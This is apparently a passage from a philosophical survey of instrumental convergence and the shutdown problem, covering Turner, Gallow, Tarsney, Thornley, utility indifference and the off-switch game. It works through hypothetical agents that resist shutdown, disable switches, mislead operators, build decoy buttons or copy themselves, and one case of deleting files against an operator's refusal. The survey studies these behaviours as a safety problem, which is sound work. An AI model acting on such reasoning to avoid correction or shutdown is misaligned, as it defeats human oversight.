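Thorstad makes a related objection to the original theorem. An agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values matter only if the agent could easily have had them instead. For example, Thorstad would help an old lady across the street. A person with his values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her produces many more shuffled values that favour a crime, but it hardly makes him more dangerous.

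Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noted that "most" weights every shuffled function equally, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They replied that even designers who try may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

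### What the count can predict

Turner has since become much more sceptical about applying his theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online presentation of the result, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thinks it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

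Turner and Tadepalli had already explained the problem in a footnote. During training, a learning algorithm uses rewards to adjust a neural network, and this changes how the network behaves in new situations. The finished network doesn't necessarily try to get as much reward as possible. A system that earns points for cataloguing photographs may end up with a goal about points, a goal about photographs, or a collection of habits that doesn't amount to a goal. Krakovna and Kramar avoid part of this difficulty by letting the learned goal differ from the training reward, but they still assume that the agent learns a goal and that a reward function can represent it.

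The count is still useful to someone who knows what the robot can do but has no idea which rewards go with which states. That person should bet three to one that the robot does better by going to the junction. If they then learn that a designer has given being off the highest reward, they should drop the bet, however many rooms there are. The bet is also only about which move is optimal. Whether the robot will make that move depends on its abilities and on what its training has produced.

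Tarsney adds that these theorems cover only rewards that add up step by step, in particular kinds of environments. He and Gallow therefore consider agents whose desires could be about anything, and their results differ.

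## Does survival still come out ahead when an agent may want anything at all?

Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would probably choose if its desires were drawn at random from all the desires it could have. These include desires about how a result is reached. For example, a robot might not mind being off as long as a particular person pressed the switch.

He grants the assumption to Bostrom for the sake of argument, without claiming that real AI systems get their desires this way. He then checks which items on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals the assumption supports. His test is weak. An option counts as convergent if an agent with *n* options has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it.

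### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow calls each way things could turn out a "world" and represents an agent's desires by assigning each world a number. How much detail a world contains matters a great deal.

Suppose the cataloguing program can either edit the maintenance schedule or leave it alone, and we distinguish worlds only by whether it finishes the catalogue. Either act could lead to the world in which it finishes. This is a *small-world* decision, meaning that at least one world could result from more than one act. If we also distinguish worlds by what the program did to the schedule, no world could result from both acts, and the decision is a *grand-world* one. The program can then prefer finishing without editing the schedule to finishing by editing it.

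In a small-world decision, some acts can never be the agent's single best choice. Gallow imagines an agent that has, for each world, an act certain to bring it about, plus a gamble that might bring about any of them. Whatever the agent wants, one of the certain acts is at least as good as the gamble. But in a grand-world decision, the agent might enjoy not knowing what will happen. Gallow proves that every act in a grand-world decision is the single best choice for infinitely many possible sets of desires.

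He thinks grand worlds are the right model for predicting what an AI will do. If an agent wants to calculate digits of pi and could pause to use humanity's atoms for something else, we shouldn't rule out in advance that it would rather not pause. Likewise, a model whose worlds leave out the act of disabling an off-switch implicitly assumes that the agent doesn't mind disabling it.

### Odds in a one-off decision

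Gallow puts three conditions on the random draw. First, our best estimate of how much the agent values a world is the same for every world, and he calls this common average μ. Second, the agent is as likely to value a world at a given amount above μ as at the same amount below it. Third, learning how much the agent values some worlds gives us no information about how much it values the others.

From these conditions he derives his Proposition 3, that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Subtracting the expected utility of one act from that of the other cancels the μ's and leaves a weighted sum of independent amounts, each as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum is as likely to be above zero as below it. This is true even if one act would keep the agent running for a thousand years and the other would destroy it at once.

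The proposition compares acts in pairs. When there are three or more, some can be likelier than others to be the best of all. In Proposition 4, Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all worlds follow the same bell curve, and proves that an act is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance. He measures this with

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_{W} P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world *W* if the agent chooses act *A*. The measure is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results, and 0.5 for one with four. If an agent has to choose between three such acts, their chances of being best are 38, 33 and 29 per cent, which are also the figures in Gallow's own illustration.

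The bias arises because averages are rarely extreme. An act with four possible results usually has an expected utility close to μ, while an act with one certain result might lead to the world the agent likes most or the one it likes least. The certain act is therefore the most likely of the three to be the best, and also the most likely to be the worst.

This bias doesn't obviously favour survival. Gallow suggests that if the agent is new and disruptive, protecting its life may leave more to chance than ending it. He also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". Someone choosing a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

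Under Proposition 5, each act in a grand-world decision with *n* acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance that the agent will choose it, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. An act comes close to this minimum if it spreads its probability over a huge number of worlds, because its expected utility is then almost exactly μ. It is best only when every rival falls below μ, and each rival has a 50 per cent chance of doing so.

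Proposition 3 also implies that any one of three acts has at most a 50 per cent chance of being the best, because it has to beat both of the others and has only a 50 per cent chance of beating each one. So if an agent has two ways of staying on and one way of going off, the chance that it goes off is between 25 and 50 per cent. It will probably stay on, but only because it has more ways of doing so. If it had two ways of going off and one of staying on, it would probably go off.

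### Decisions with several steps

Survival is useful mainly because it lets an agent act later, and a one-off decision includes no later actions. Gallow therefore turns to decisions with several steps. In a game he calls Take or Wait, the agent sees a new prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits for the next one.

Suppose there are five prizes, and an agent that reaches the last day has to take the fifth. It has five plans, one for each prize. If the values of the prizes are independent draws from the same bell curve, each plan has a 1 in 5 chance of being best. Four of the plans begin with waiting, so there is an 80 per cent chance that the agent waits on the first day. This is consistent with Proposition 3, because taking the first prize still has an even chance of beating any other *single* plan, such as holding out for the fourth.

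Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose at each later step and takes those choices as given. Gallow finds that both are biased towards having further choices. The resolute agent is biased because more of its plans begin by waiting, and the sophisticated agent because it compares today's prize with the best of all the later ones.

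The same mechanism favours keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it have *a* or *b* with its old desires, whichever it prefers, while changing them only lets it have *a* with new desires. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If the values of these three results are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 2/3.

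He considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although it too has exceptions. For example, an agent might want only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes its goal back. This agent has no reason to protect its goal, since the best way to achieve it is to press the left button and let the goal change.

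An agent can be biased towards keeping its desires without being biased towards staying alive. If it dies, it no longer has its desires, but it hasn't exchanged them for different ones. So it might well accept permanent shutdown and still resist reprogramming.

### Choices without survival

Gallow denies that Take or Wait is an argument for survival, though it looks like one because taking a prize ends the game much as shutdown ends an agent's activity. Gallow's reason is that the bias is towards acts that *allow* more choices, which may not be the acts that keep the agent alive.

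In his example, the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive for certain and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game lasts up to nine rounds, the agent has ten plans: stop at once, play one round and stop, and so on up to playing all nine. Nine of the ten begin with pulling the trigger, so if every plan were equally likely to be best, the agent would have a 90 per cent chance of pulling it.

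The plans aren't quite equally likely to be best, because the longer ones leave more to chance. With only two rounds and values drawn from a bell curve, the agent has about a 64 per cent chance of pulling the trigger, slightly less than the two thirds that counting plans suggests. It tends to pull the trigger because more of its plans start with the gun than with safety, and it has no special desire to live that would count against them, not because it wants to die.

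The example depends on the safe option leaving the agent alive with nothing further to decide, which is unusual. If the agent could keep making choices after playing safe, the same bias could favour safety. An ordinary shutdown decision is much closer to this second case, because being off leaves no choices and staying on leaves at least a few. Gallow accepts that the two biases may overlap in particular decisions.

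Gallow mainly concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds to an agent with random desires making choices that promote its survival. He ends the paper with a more limited claim, that for most items on Bostrom's list there are *some* decisions in which the agent is no more likely than not to pursue them. The examples support only the limited claim. The Russian roulette example shows that such decisions exist, but the main conclusion also depends on how common they are, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face.

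### Which desires are likely?

Gallow (2023) posted an early version of the paper, *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*, on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. One reader objected that the one-off decision behind Proposition 3 leaves out the point of instrumental convergence, which is that an agent can put itself in a better position to pursue its goals later. The reader expected that, given a million steps in which to change the world, most agents with random goals would use early steps to improve their technology. Gallow answered that two opposing biases apply. An early step that opens up more choices is favoured because more plans include it, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

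The reader replied that Proposition 3 answers the wrong question. Suppose an agent can either make a million small changes to the world or spend its first step improving its technology and then make much larger changes. Any one plan that begins with better technology has an even chance of beating any one plan that doesn't. But we want to know how often the best plan begins with better technology. The reader proposed applying the 1/*n* test to first actions instead of whole plans. This seems right, and it applies to survival too. Staying on is the first step of many plans, so even if each of those plans has an even chance of beating shutdown, it doesn't follow that staying on has only an even chance.

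The reader also suggested a version with neither bias, in which every result is certain and better technology leaves the agent with the same number of actions. Whether technology still has the advantage depends on how desires are distributed. For example, suppose a dial starts at 0 and an agent has six moves. It can turn the dial one notch left or right on each move and finish at one of seven positions from −6 to 6. Or it can spend the first move upgrading its motor, turn the dial 100 notches left or right on each of the other five, and finish at one of six positions from −500 to 500.

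If all 13 positions have independent values drawn from the same distribution, there is a 6/13 chance, or 46 per cent, that the best one requires the upgrade. If the agent instead values nearby positions almost equally, the seven positions around zero are about as good as each other, so together they count as roughly one option against six. The chance that the upgrade is worthwhile then rises towards 6/7, or 86 per cent.

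Other readers objected to the independence condition itself, arguing that an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. For example, the owner might get a coffee in two worlds, with the robot disabling its off-switch in only one of them. Under Gallow's conditions, we could learn that the robot loves one of these worlds and still have no evidence about whether it loves the other. An agent that cares only about coffee values both equally, and the chance of drawing such an agent is zero. Yet people who worry about off-switches are mostly worried about agents of roughly that kind.

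When another reader doubted that his models matched reality, Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, and asked which distribution would be right if his was wrong. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who says that "most" goals favour survival. In a debate about pausing AI development, the AI researcher Nora Belrose asked how anyone could define a measure on the space of possible minds that wasn't totally arbitrary. If nobody can, then neither the claim that most possible minds want to survive nor the claim that the odds are even has a clear meaning.

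One reply to the draft was that the only non-arbitrary measure is the one produced by training actual AI systems. Thorstad argues that this measure is much less alarming than a random draw, because systems trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge learn a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, to suppose that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave moral reasons. Such a conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do if it could reach its own off-switch, but it is at least evidence about a goal-directed system that somebody might build.

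### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney also supposes that we know nothing about an agent's goals, but he makes weaker assumptions about how they are distributed. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't make a utility function more or less likely, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent, so his results also cover agents that put similar values on many outcomes.

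He defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a ranking of the situations an agent could choose to be in. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

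He ranks by power, which he understands as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Suppose a lamp in a hall will be red, green or blue tonight. If a robot is off, a timer picks the colour, each with a chance of 1/3. If the robot is on, it can choose any colour, or roll a die to match the timer's odds. The robot therefore has every lottery over the colours available when it is on, and only the timer's when it is off.

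Tarsney proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. This is called strict convergence. Convergence is absolute if the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it does with the lamp. A robot with any preference between the colours can improve on the timer by moving a little probability from a colour it likes less to one it likes more, so it will prefer to be on.

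He applies the same reasoning to survival. A dead agent cannot act, so it has only one lottery available. If a living agent could also get that lottery by doing nothing, then survival always gives it at least as much power as death, and typically more in every direction.

An agent that strictly prefers to be on will also accept some risk to stay on, and how much depends on its goals. Suppose disabling the switch might break the lamp, and a broken lamp is worth 0 to the robot. If red is worth 1 and the other colours are worth 0.1 each, being off is worth 0.4, so the robot should accept any risk of breakage below 60 per cent. If the other colours are worth 0.97 each, being off is worth 0.98, and the robot should accept only a risk below 2 per cent.

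Tarsney admits that his treatment of survival is somewhat idealised. An agent that has resisted shutdown and then does nothing may not get the same results as one that accepted shutdown. For instance, its operators may stop trusting it, or its idle program may take up a server they need.

Suppose disabling the switch also blows a fuse, so the lamp can no longer be blue. Staying on still lets the robot choose red or green, but blue is possible only if the robot is switched off, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. A robot that wants only blue should let its operators switch it off. Even so, each colour is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, so there is at least a two-thirds chance that red or green is as good as anything it could get, in which case it should stay on.

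### Options that nobody can rank

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, as the fuse does. Tarsney therefore tries looser definitions of power, which compare how much control an agent has without requiring it to control the same outcomes. One still gives strict convergence. It applies when relabelling the outcomes could make the larger set of lotteries extend beyond the smaller one in every direction.

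An option that includes another after outcomes are relabelled is not necessarily more likely to be chosen. Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option includes the first once the labels X and Y are swapped, but both of its lotteries give less chance to X and more to Y than the first option does. Agents that prefer X to Y take the first option and those that prefer Y take the second, so the odds are even despite the extra lottery.

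He then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents are likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of control, a veto and a boost. When there are four possible outcomes, a veto lets an agent rule out one, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/6 each.

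| The agent's utilities | Value of the veto | Value of the boost | It prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the other three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 | The veto |
| One outcome is worth 1, the other three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | The boost |

The agent in the first row mainly needs protection from the one outcome it dislikes, while the agent in the second row needs help getting the one outcome it wants. Tarsney's conditions allow one distribution in which nearly all agents are like the first and another in which nearly all are like the second. Without knowing more about where the agents' goals come from, we can't say which kind of control a random agent will probably choose.

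A shutdown decision could take this form. If operators let an agent that accepts shutdown name one outcome its successor must avoid, accepting gives the agent a veto, while staying on might give it a boost. We then can't predict from the general tendency to seek power whether the agent will resist shutdown.

Predictions are firmer for agents that could gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser prefers any other situation to having absolute power, and most other situations are strictly worse for the agent. Small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive. He expects most such agents to find near-absolute power tempting unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very serious downsides.

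Few agents have anything like the absolute power over the world that the robot has over its lamp. If future AI systems exist alongside many other powerful actors, seeking power may be risky and may mean giving up things they want. Tarsney thinks the general tendency to seek power may then be of little use in predicting their behaviour. An agent that could avoid shutdown only by hiding from its operators, with little influence over anything else, would be far from having absolute power. Tarsney also points out that precise odds matter less when the stakes are catastrophic, since a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

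### One switch, two sets of odds

The lamp example, with no fuse and no risk of breakage, shows where the two accounts differ. The robot can let its operators switch it off, in which case the timer sets the colour, or it can disable the switch and choose the colour itself.

If the robot cares only about the colour, as in Tarsney's framework with colours as the outcomes, it disables the switch with probability 1. In a grand-world version, each world also includes what happened to the switch, so the three colours give six worlds, three with the robot off and three with the switch disabled. Suppose the values of these worlds are independent draws from the same bell curve. Letting the operators switch the robot off is then worth the average of the first three draws, and disabling the switch is worth the highest of the other three. The robot disables the switch about 81 per cent of the time.

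| What the robot can care about | Who picks the colour if it stays on | Chance that it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The colour only | The robot | 100% |
| The colour and the switch together | The robot | About 81% |
| The colour only | The timer | 50% |
| The colour and the switch together | The timer | 50% |

In the third row, the robot is indifferent, and Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random. In the fourth row, disabling the switch and leaving it alone are just two acts with different results, so Proposition 3 applies. When staying on gives the robot no control over the lamp, both accounts imply that it is as likely to disable the switch as to leave it alone.

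When staying on does give the robot control, the accounts differ because Gallow lets it care about the switch itself. Some robots dislike disabling the switch so much that no colour makes up for it. But even on his assumptions, the robot is much more likely than not to stay on in this decision. His even odds compare shutdown with each single plan for staying on, such as disabling the switch and choosing red.

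Tarsney briefly considers agents that care about their own acts. He accepts that nothing would then be absolutely convergent, because an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to any given act. But if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion is no more likely than an equally strong attraction, so he thinks the agent might still be more likely than not to choose power.

The lamp example partly supports him. Suppose the robot gives its favourite colour a utility of 1 and the others 0, so that it gains 2/3 by making the choice itself. Suppose also that its attitude to disabling switches adds between −1 and 1 to the value of doing so, with every amount equally likely. It disables the switch unless that amount is below −2/3, so the chance that it does is 83 per cent. If the amount can be anywhere between −10 and 10, the chance falls to 53 per cent. The stronger an agent's aversion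 or attraction to disabling the switch might be, the less we can predict from its interest in the lamp whether it will do so.

Designers can influence this attitude, and if they could reliably give the robot an aversion worth more than 2/3, it would leave the switch alone every time.

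## Can an agent be instrumentally rational and have no preference for surviving?

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) presents decision theorists with the engineering problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why these requirements are hard to combine.

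### Three theorems about a button

Suppose the cataloguing program has a shutdown button. If the program leaves it alone, there is a 30 per cent chance that the operators press it. The program can lower this chance to 10 per cent by trying to prevent the press, or raise it to 90 per cent by trying to cause one. In the first theorem, these acts change only the chance of a press. They use no resources, and they don't affect what happens afterwards, whether or not the operators press the button.

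Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each act by what it predicts will follow.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them.
5. Its preferences are transitive.
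6. It prefers one prospect to another if and only if it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome where nobody presses it, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome where somebody does. Suppose, as before, that the program gives finishing the catalogue a utility of 1 and being off with 600 descriptions a utility of 0.3.

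| Act | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 30% | 0.79 |
| Try to prevent the press | 10% | 0.93 |
| Try to cause the press | 90% | 0.37 |

The theorem doesn't need these utilities, or even complete preferences. It needs only the fact that the program ranks finishing above being off.

The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way. Thornley's second theorem shows that such an agent is hard to create if it must also be useful and have complete preferences. His example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts before an early or a late shutdown. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown comes at the same time. If it is indifferent between 3 facts early and 2 facts late, for example, it must prefer 4 facts early to 2 facts late. There are 36 ways to pair an early history with a late one, and the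 agent can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, so it must prefer one history to the other in at least 30.

In practice, tampering takes time and effort, which is why the coffee robot sometimes did better to leave its switch alone. The third theorem shows that this may not deter a patient agent. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and attaches no value to a step in which it discovers nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it discovering the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent shutdown. Designers could make an agent impatient, but an agent that won't accept small losses now for larger gains later can't do much useful work.

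To be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button, designers have to make it violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions or put it in a situation the theorems don't cover. Some assumptions are poor candidates for violation, because an agent that can't think one step ahead, or doesn't prefer better chances of getting what it wants, would be useless for most purposes.

### Making the agent dislike tampering

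Designers could train the program to dislike interfering with the button, so that it violates the third assumption. Thornley doubts that anyone could rely on the result. The program might learn not to block the operators' way to the button but still be willing to mislead them, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. Designers could train it against each of these tricks, but they would have trouble telling whether it had learned a general aversion or a list of particular ones.

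The aversion might also be too weak. It could be strong enough for every situation in training but be outweighed when the program finds an unusually good opportunity, as the coffee robot's respect for its owner's wishes was when it was carrying medicine.

Giving the aversion to tampering absolute priority over the task would ensure that it is strong enough to outweigh the task. This requires dropping the continuity axiom and using non-Archimedean utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes such utilities among the things a safe agent needs. But absolute priority would not help if the agent had learned the wrong idea of tampering.

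Even with a perfect aversion, the program would still prefer finishing the catalogue to being off, and would prefer that a power cut disable the button. The remaining proposals are meant to change that preference.

### Balancing the two outcomes

Soares and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for an addition to an agent's utility function that would make it accept shutdown without changing the rest of its behaviour. One approach, *utility indifference*, gives the agent a bonus for being off equal to what it loses by being shut down. For the cataloguing program, which gets 1 for finishing and 0.3 for being off, the bonus would be 0.7, so the program would gain nothing by protecting itself.

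A fixed bonus balances only one pair of outcomes. If the program finds that it can describe only 900 photographs before its deadline, shutting down with the bonus becomes the better option, so the program has a reason to cause its own shutdown. The bonus therefore has to change with the program's prospects. According to Cullen, Garland and colleagues in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Armstrong's version (2015) uses a correcting term that keeps the expected utility of staying on equal to that of shutting down.

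An agent with a varying bonus violates Thornley's assumption that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available. Suppose the program can produce at most 900 descriptions, so being off scores the same as producing 900. A faster disk then lets it describe all 1,000. Being off now scores the same as producing 1,000, so the program prefers being off to stopping at 900, although neither outcome has changed.

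Thornley sees some promise in this approach, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to be reliably shutdownable. *The Off-Switch Game* says their result shows that a robot can, at best, be made indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Indifference to shutdown is a weak protection. It removes a program's reason to resist shutdown without giving it any reason to cooperate, so any small advantage can determine what the program does. If clearing the maintenance schedule freed some disk space and made the cataloguing slightly faster, an indifferent program would clear it. If the shutdown button broke, the program wouldn't spend even a second repairing it.

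### Wanting to be off

Goldstein and Robinson (2025) went further in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. According to Cullen and colleagues' summary, they suggested giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down and making useful work a means to that end. The cataloguing program, for example, might need a password to shut itself down. If its operators gave it the password only once the catalogue was complete, the program would describe photographs in order to shut down.

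This program could reason perfectly about means and ends. Its final goal is to be shut down, and it keeps running only because it doesn't yet have the password. Either this program or Martin and colleagues' agent, whose rewards are always negative, is enough to show that instrumental rationality doesn't by itself imply a preference for surviving.

An agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, according to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), because it will shut itself down instead of doing its tasks if it can. The password is meant to prevent this, but Thornley's first theorem still applies, and the program will try to get the button pressed in any way that works. If the operators switch off programs that misbehave, the program may get switched off sooner by deleting a few photographs than by describing 400 of them.

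An agent whose goal is to be off permanently might also have a temporary reason to stay on. If it expects the operators to restart it after a maintenance shutdown, it could resist that shutdown to finish earning its shutdown password. The designers would have to specify which kind of shutdown the agent wants and make honest work the easiest way to get it.

### Treating the switch as information

In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can carry out a planned action immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off.

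Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the act is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which is true and will stop the act only if it is harmful.

$$EU(\text{act at once}) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

$$EU(\text{switch itself off}) = 0$$

$$EU(\text{let the human decide}) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot gains 4 by leaving its switch working, because the human will use it only if the act would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse for the robot than its other options. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be good or bad.

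This robot maximises expected utility and has complete preferences, but it has no settled preference for being on. It prefers to continue if the human lets it and to be off if the human reaches for the switch. Thornley's first theorem doesn't apply, because the robot's choice affects what it can expect if it stays on. The act is worth 10 for certain if the robot asks and the human lets it continue, but only 2 on average if the robot disables the switch and continues.

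*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that when the human isn't perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. A robot that is sure its act is worth +10 can only lose by giving such a human a chance to stop it.

The robot also has to trust the human's judgement. Suppose the human makes the right decision with probability *r*, whether the act is good or bad. Letting the human decide is then worth

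$$0.6 \times 10r - 0.4 \times 10(1-r) = 10r - 4,$$

which is more than 2 only if *r* is above 0.6. If the robot becomes 95 per cent sure that its act is good, it should defer only to a human who is right more than 95 per cent of the time. So a robot that learns a great deal about what people want may lose its reason to defer, unless people's decisions are still more reliable than its own.

A robot is sometimes right to withhold an off-switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler one. But the car's reasoning would be just as valid if it had wrongly concluded that an adult passenger was no better at judging the situation. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that designers have to find a balance, because a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an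 irrational human, while one that is too uncertain keeps deferring and gets too little done.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a robot may also be able to find out what the human wants in some other way, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, the robot might disable the switch, read the human's diary, and then decide what to do. If the diary is as informative as the human's decision and costs nothing to read, this plan is also worth 6. If the human sometimes presses the switch by mistake, it is worth more.

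Even a rational human can pose difficulties if the human and the robot know different things. Suppose the cataloguing program can see that 300 files are duplicates, but its operator sees only a request to delete 300 files and would refuse any request that large. The program learns nothing about the files from the refusal, and it might serve the operator better by deleting them anyway. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either the human or the AI more information can make the AI defer more or less often.

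In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, which Thorstad cites, Sven Neth (2025) raises the more basic objection that an AI might not value learning and, even if it does, might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The off-switch result is a case of the theorem that free information never has negative expected value for an expected-utility maximiser, so an agent that follows a different decision rule might turn the information down. An agent that expects the human to be manipulated, mistaken or in a hurry also can't be sure that a press of the switch reflects what the human actually prefers.

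The approach depends on giving the robot the human's good as its final goal. A program whose only goal is a complete catalogue is certain of that goal, so it has no reason to treat a press of the button as a correction.

### What a request changes

Thorstad thinks something like the off-switch result holds much more widely. He objects that Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent does when nobody has asked it to shut down. Such an agent might well prefer to keep working and still obey a request to stop, like Thorstad's dog. The safety problem is about agents that people *have* asked to stop. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request changes both the agent's beliefs and its preferences.

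A request to stop is evidence that continuing may do serious harm. Suppose the cataloguing program also assigns a utility of −50 to damaging the library's archive. It initially estimates a 1 per cent chance of damage if it keeps running, and expects to finish the catalogue otherwise. Running then has an expected utility of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, compared with 0.3 for being off. If an urgent request to stop raises the estimated chance of damage to 10 per cent, the expected utility of running falls to 0.9 − 5 = −4.1, and the program should help the operators turn it off.

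The request to stop also becomes part of the history that the agent evaluates, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may mind tampering with a button after such a request. If it does, it violates Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering in itself. Thorstad concludes that anyone who uses the theorem to argue that AI systems will resist shutdown on the way to a catastrophe has to assume that they will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them. Thornley argues that it will be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that this is a much weaker claim, since his dog doesn't always do what he wants either but is no threat to his life.

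This is a good objection to the use of the theorem in arguments about catastrophe. It does less to show that a purely calculative agent with an unfriendly or very narrow goal would accept shutdown. If a program's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, an urgent request to stop is no evidence that it has miscalculated. The request is evidence that someone is about to press the shutdown button, which makes preventing the press more valuable. So a request can make an agent more willing to shut down if it cares about whatever led people to make the request, and more determined to resist if it doesn't.

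### Comparing only histories of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. The agent has preferences between many pairs of histories that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between histories that end at different times. He calls this condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST.

Suppose the cataloguing program will stop at either six or eight. A program that satisfies POST prefers stopping at six with 800 descriptions to stopping at six with 700, and stopping at eight with 1,000 to stopping at eight with 900. It has no preference between stopping at six with 800 and stopping at eight with 1,000.

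Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If the program were indifferent between 800 descriptions with shutdown at six and 900 with shutdown at eight, adding one description to the later total would make it prefer the later shutdown. Under POST, it still has no preference after that description is added, or after a hundred more. The designers therefore don't have to calculate an exact bonus and keep adjusting it.

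Most real acts don't determine when a shutdown will happen, but only make some times more likely than others. In Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, he proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule for these cases, which Cullen and colleagues call Neutrality+. For each possible length of history *l*, the agent works out how well it would do if it ran for that long. It then adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. If acts *X* and *Y* both leave the same finite set of lengths possible, it chooses *X* over *Y* when

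$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l).$$

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the program's operators will stop it at six and a 20 per cent chance that they will stop it at eight. Editing the schedule would lower the chance of a stop at six to 20 per cent, but would take the time the program needs to describe 10 photographs. The table counts only the photographs the program has yet to describe.

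| Act | If it stops at six | If it stops at eight | Expected number | Sum of the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the schedule alone | 200 | 400 | 240 | 600 |
| Edit the schedule | 190 | 390 | 350 | 580 |

A program that maximises the expected number of descriptions edits the schedule, but one that follows Neutrality+ doesn't, because editing would mean 10 fewer descriptions no matter when the shutdown came. Cullen and colleagues compare following Neutrality+ with how you might act if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment. You would still have plans and carry them out as well as you could in whatever time you had.

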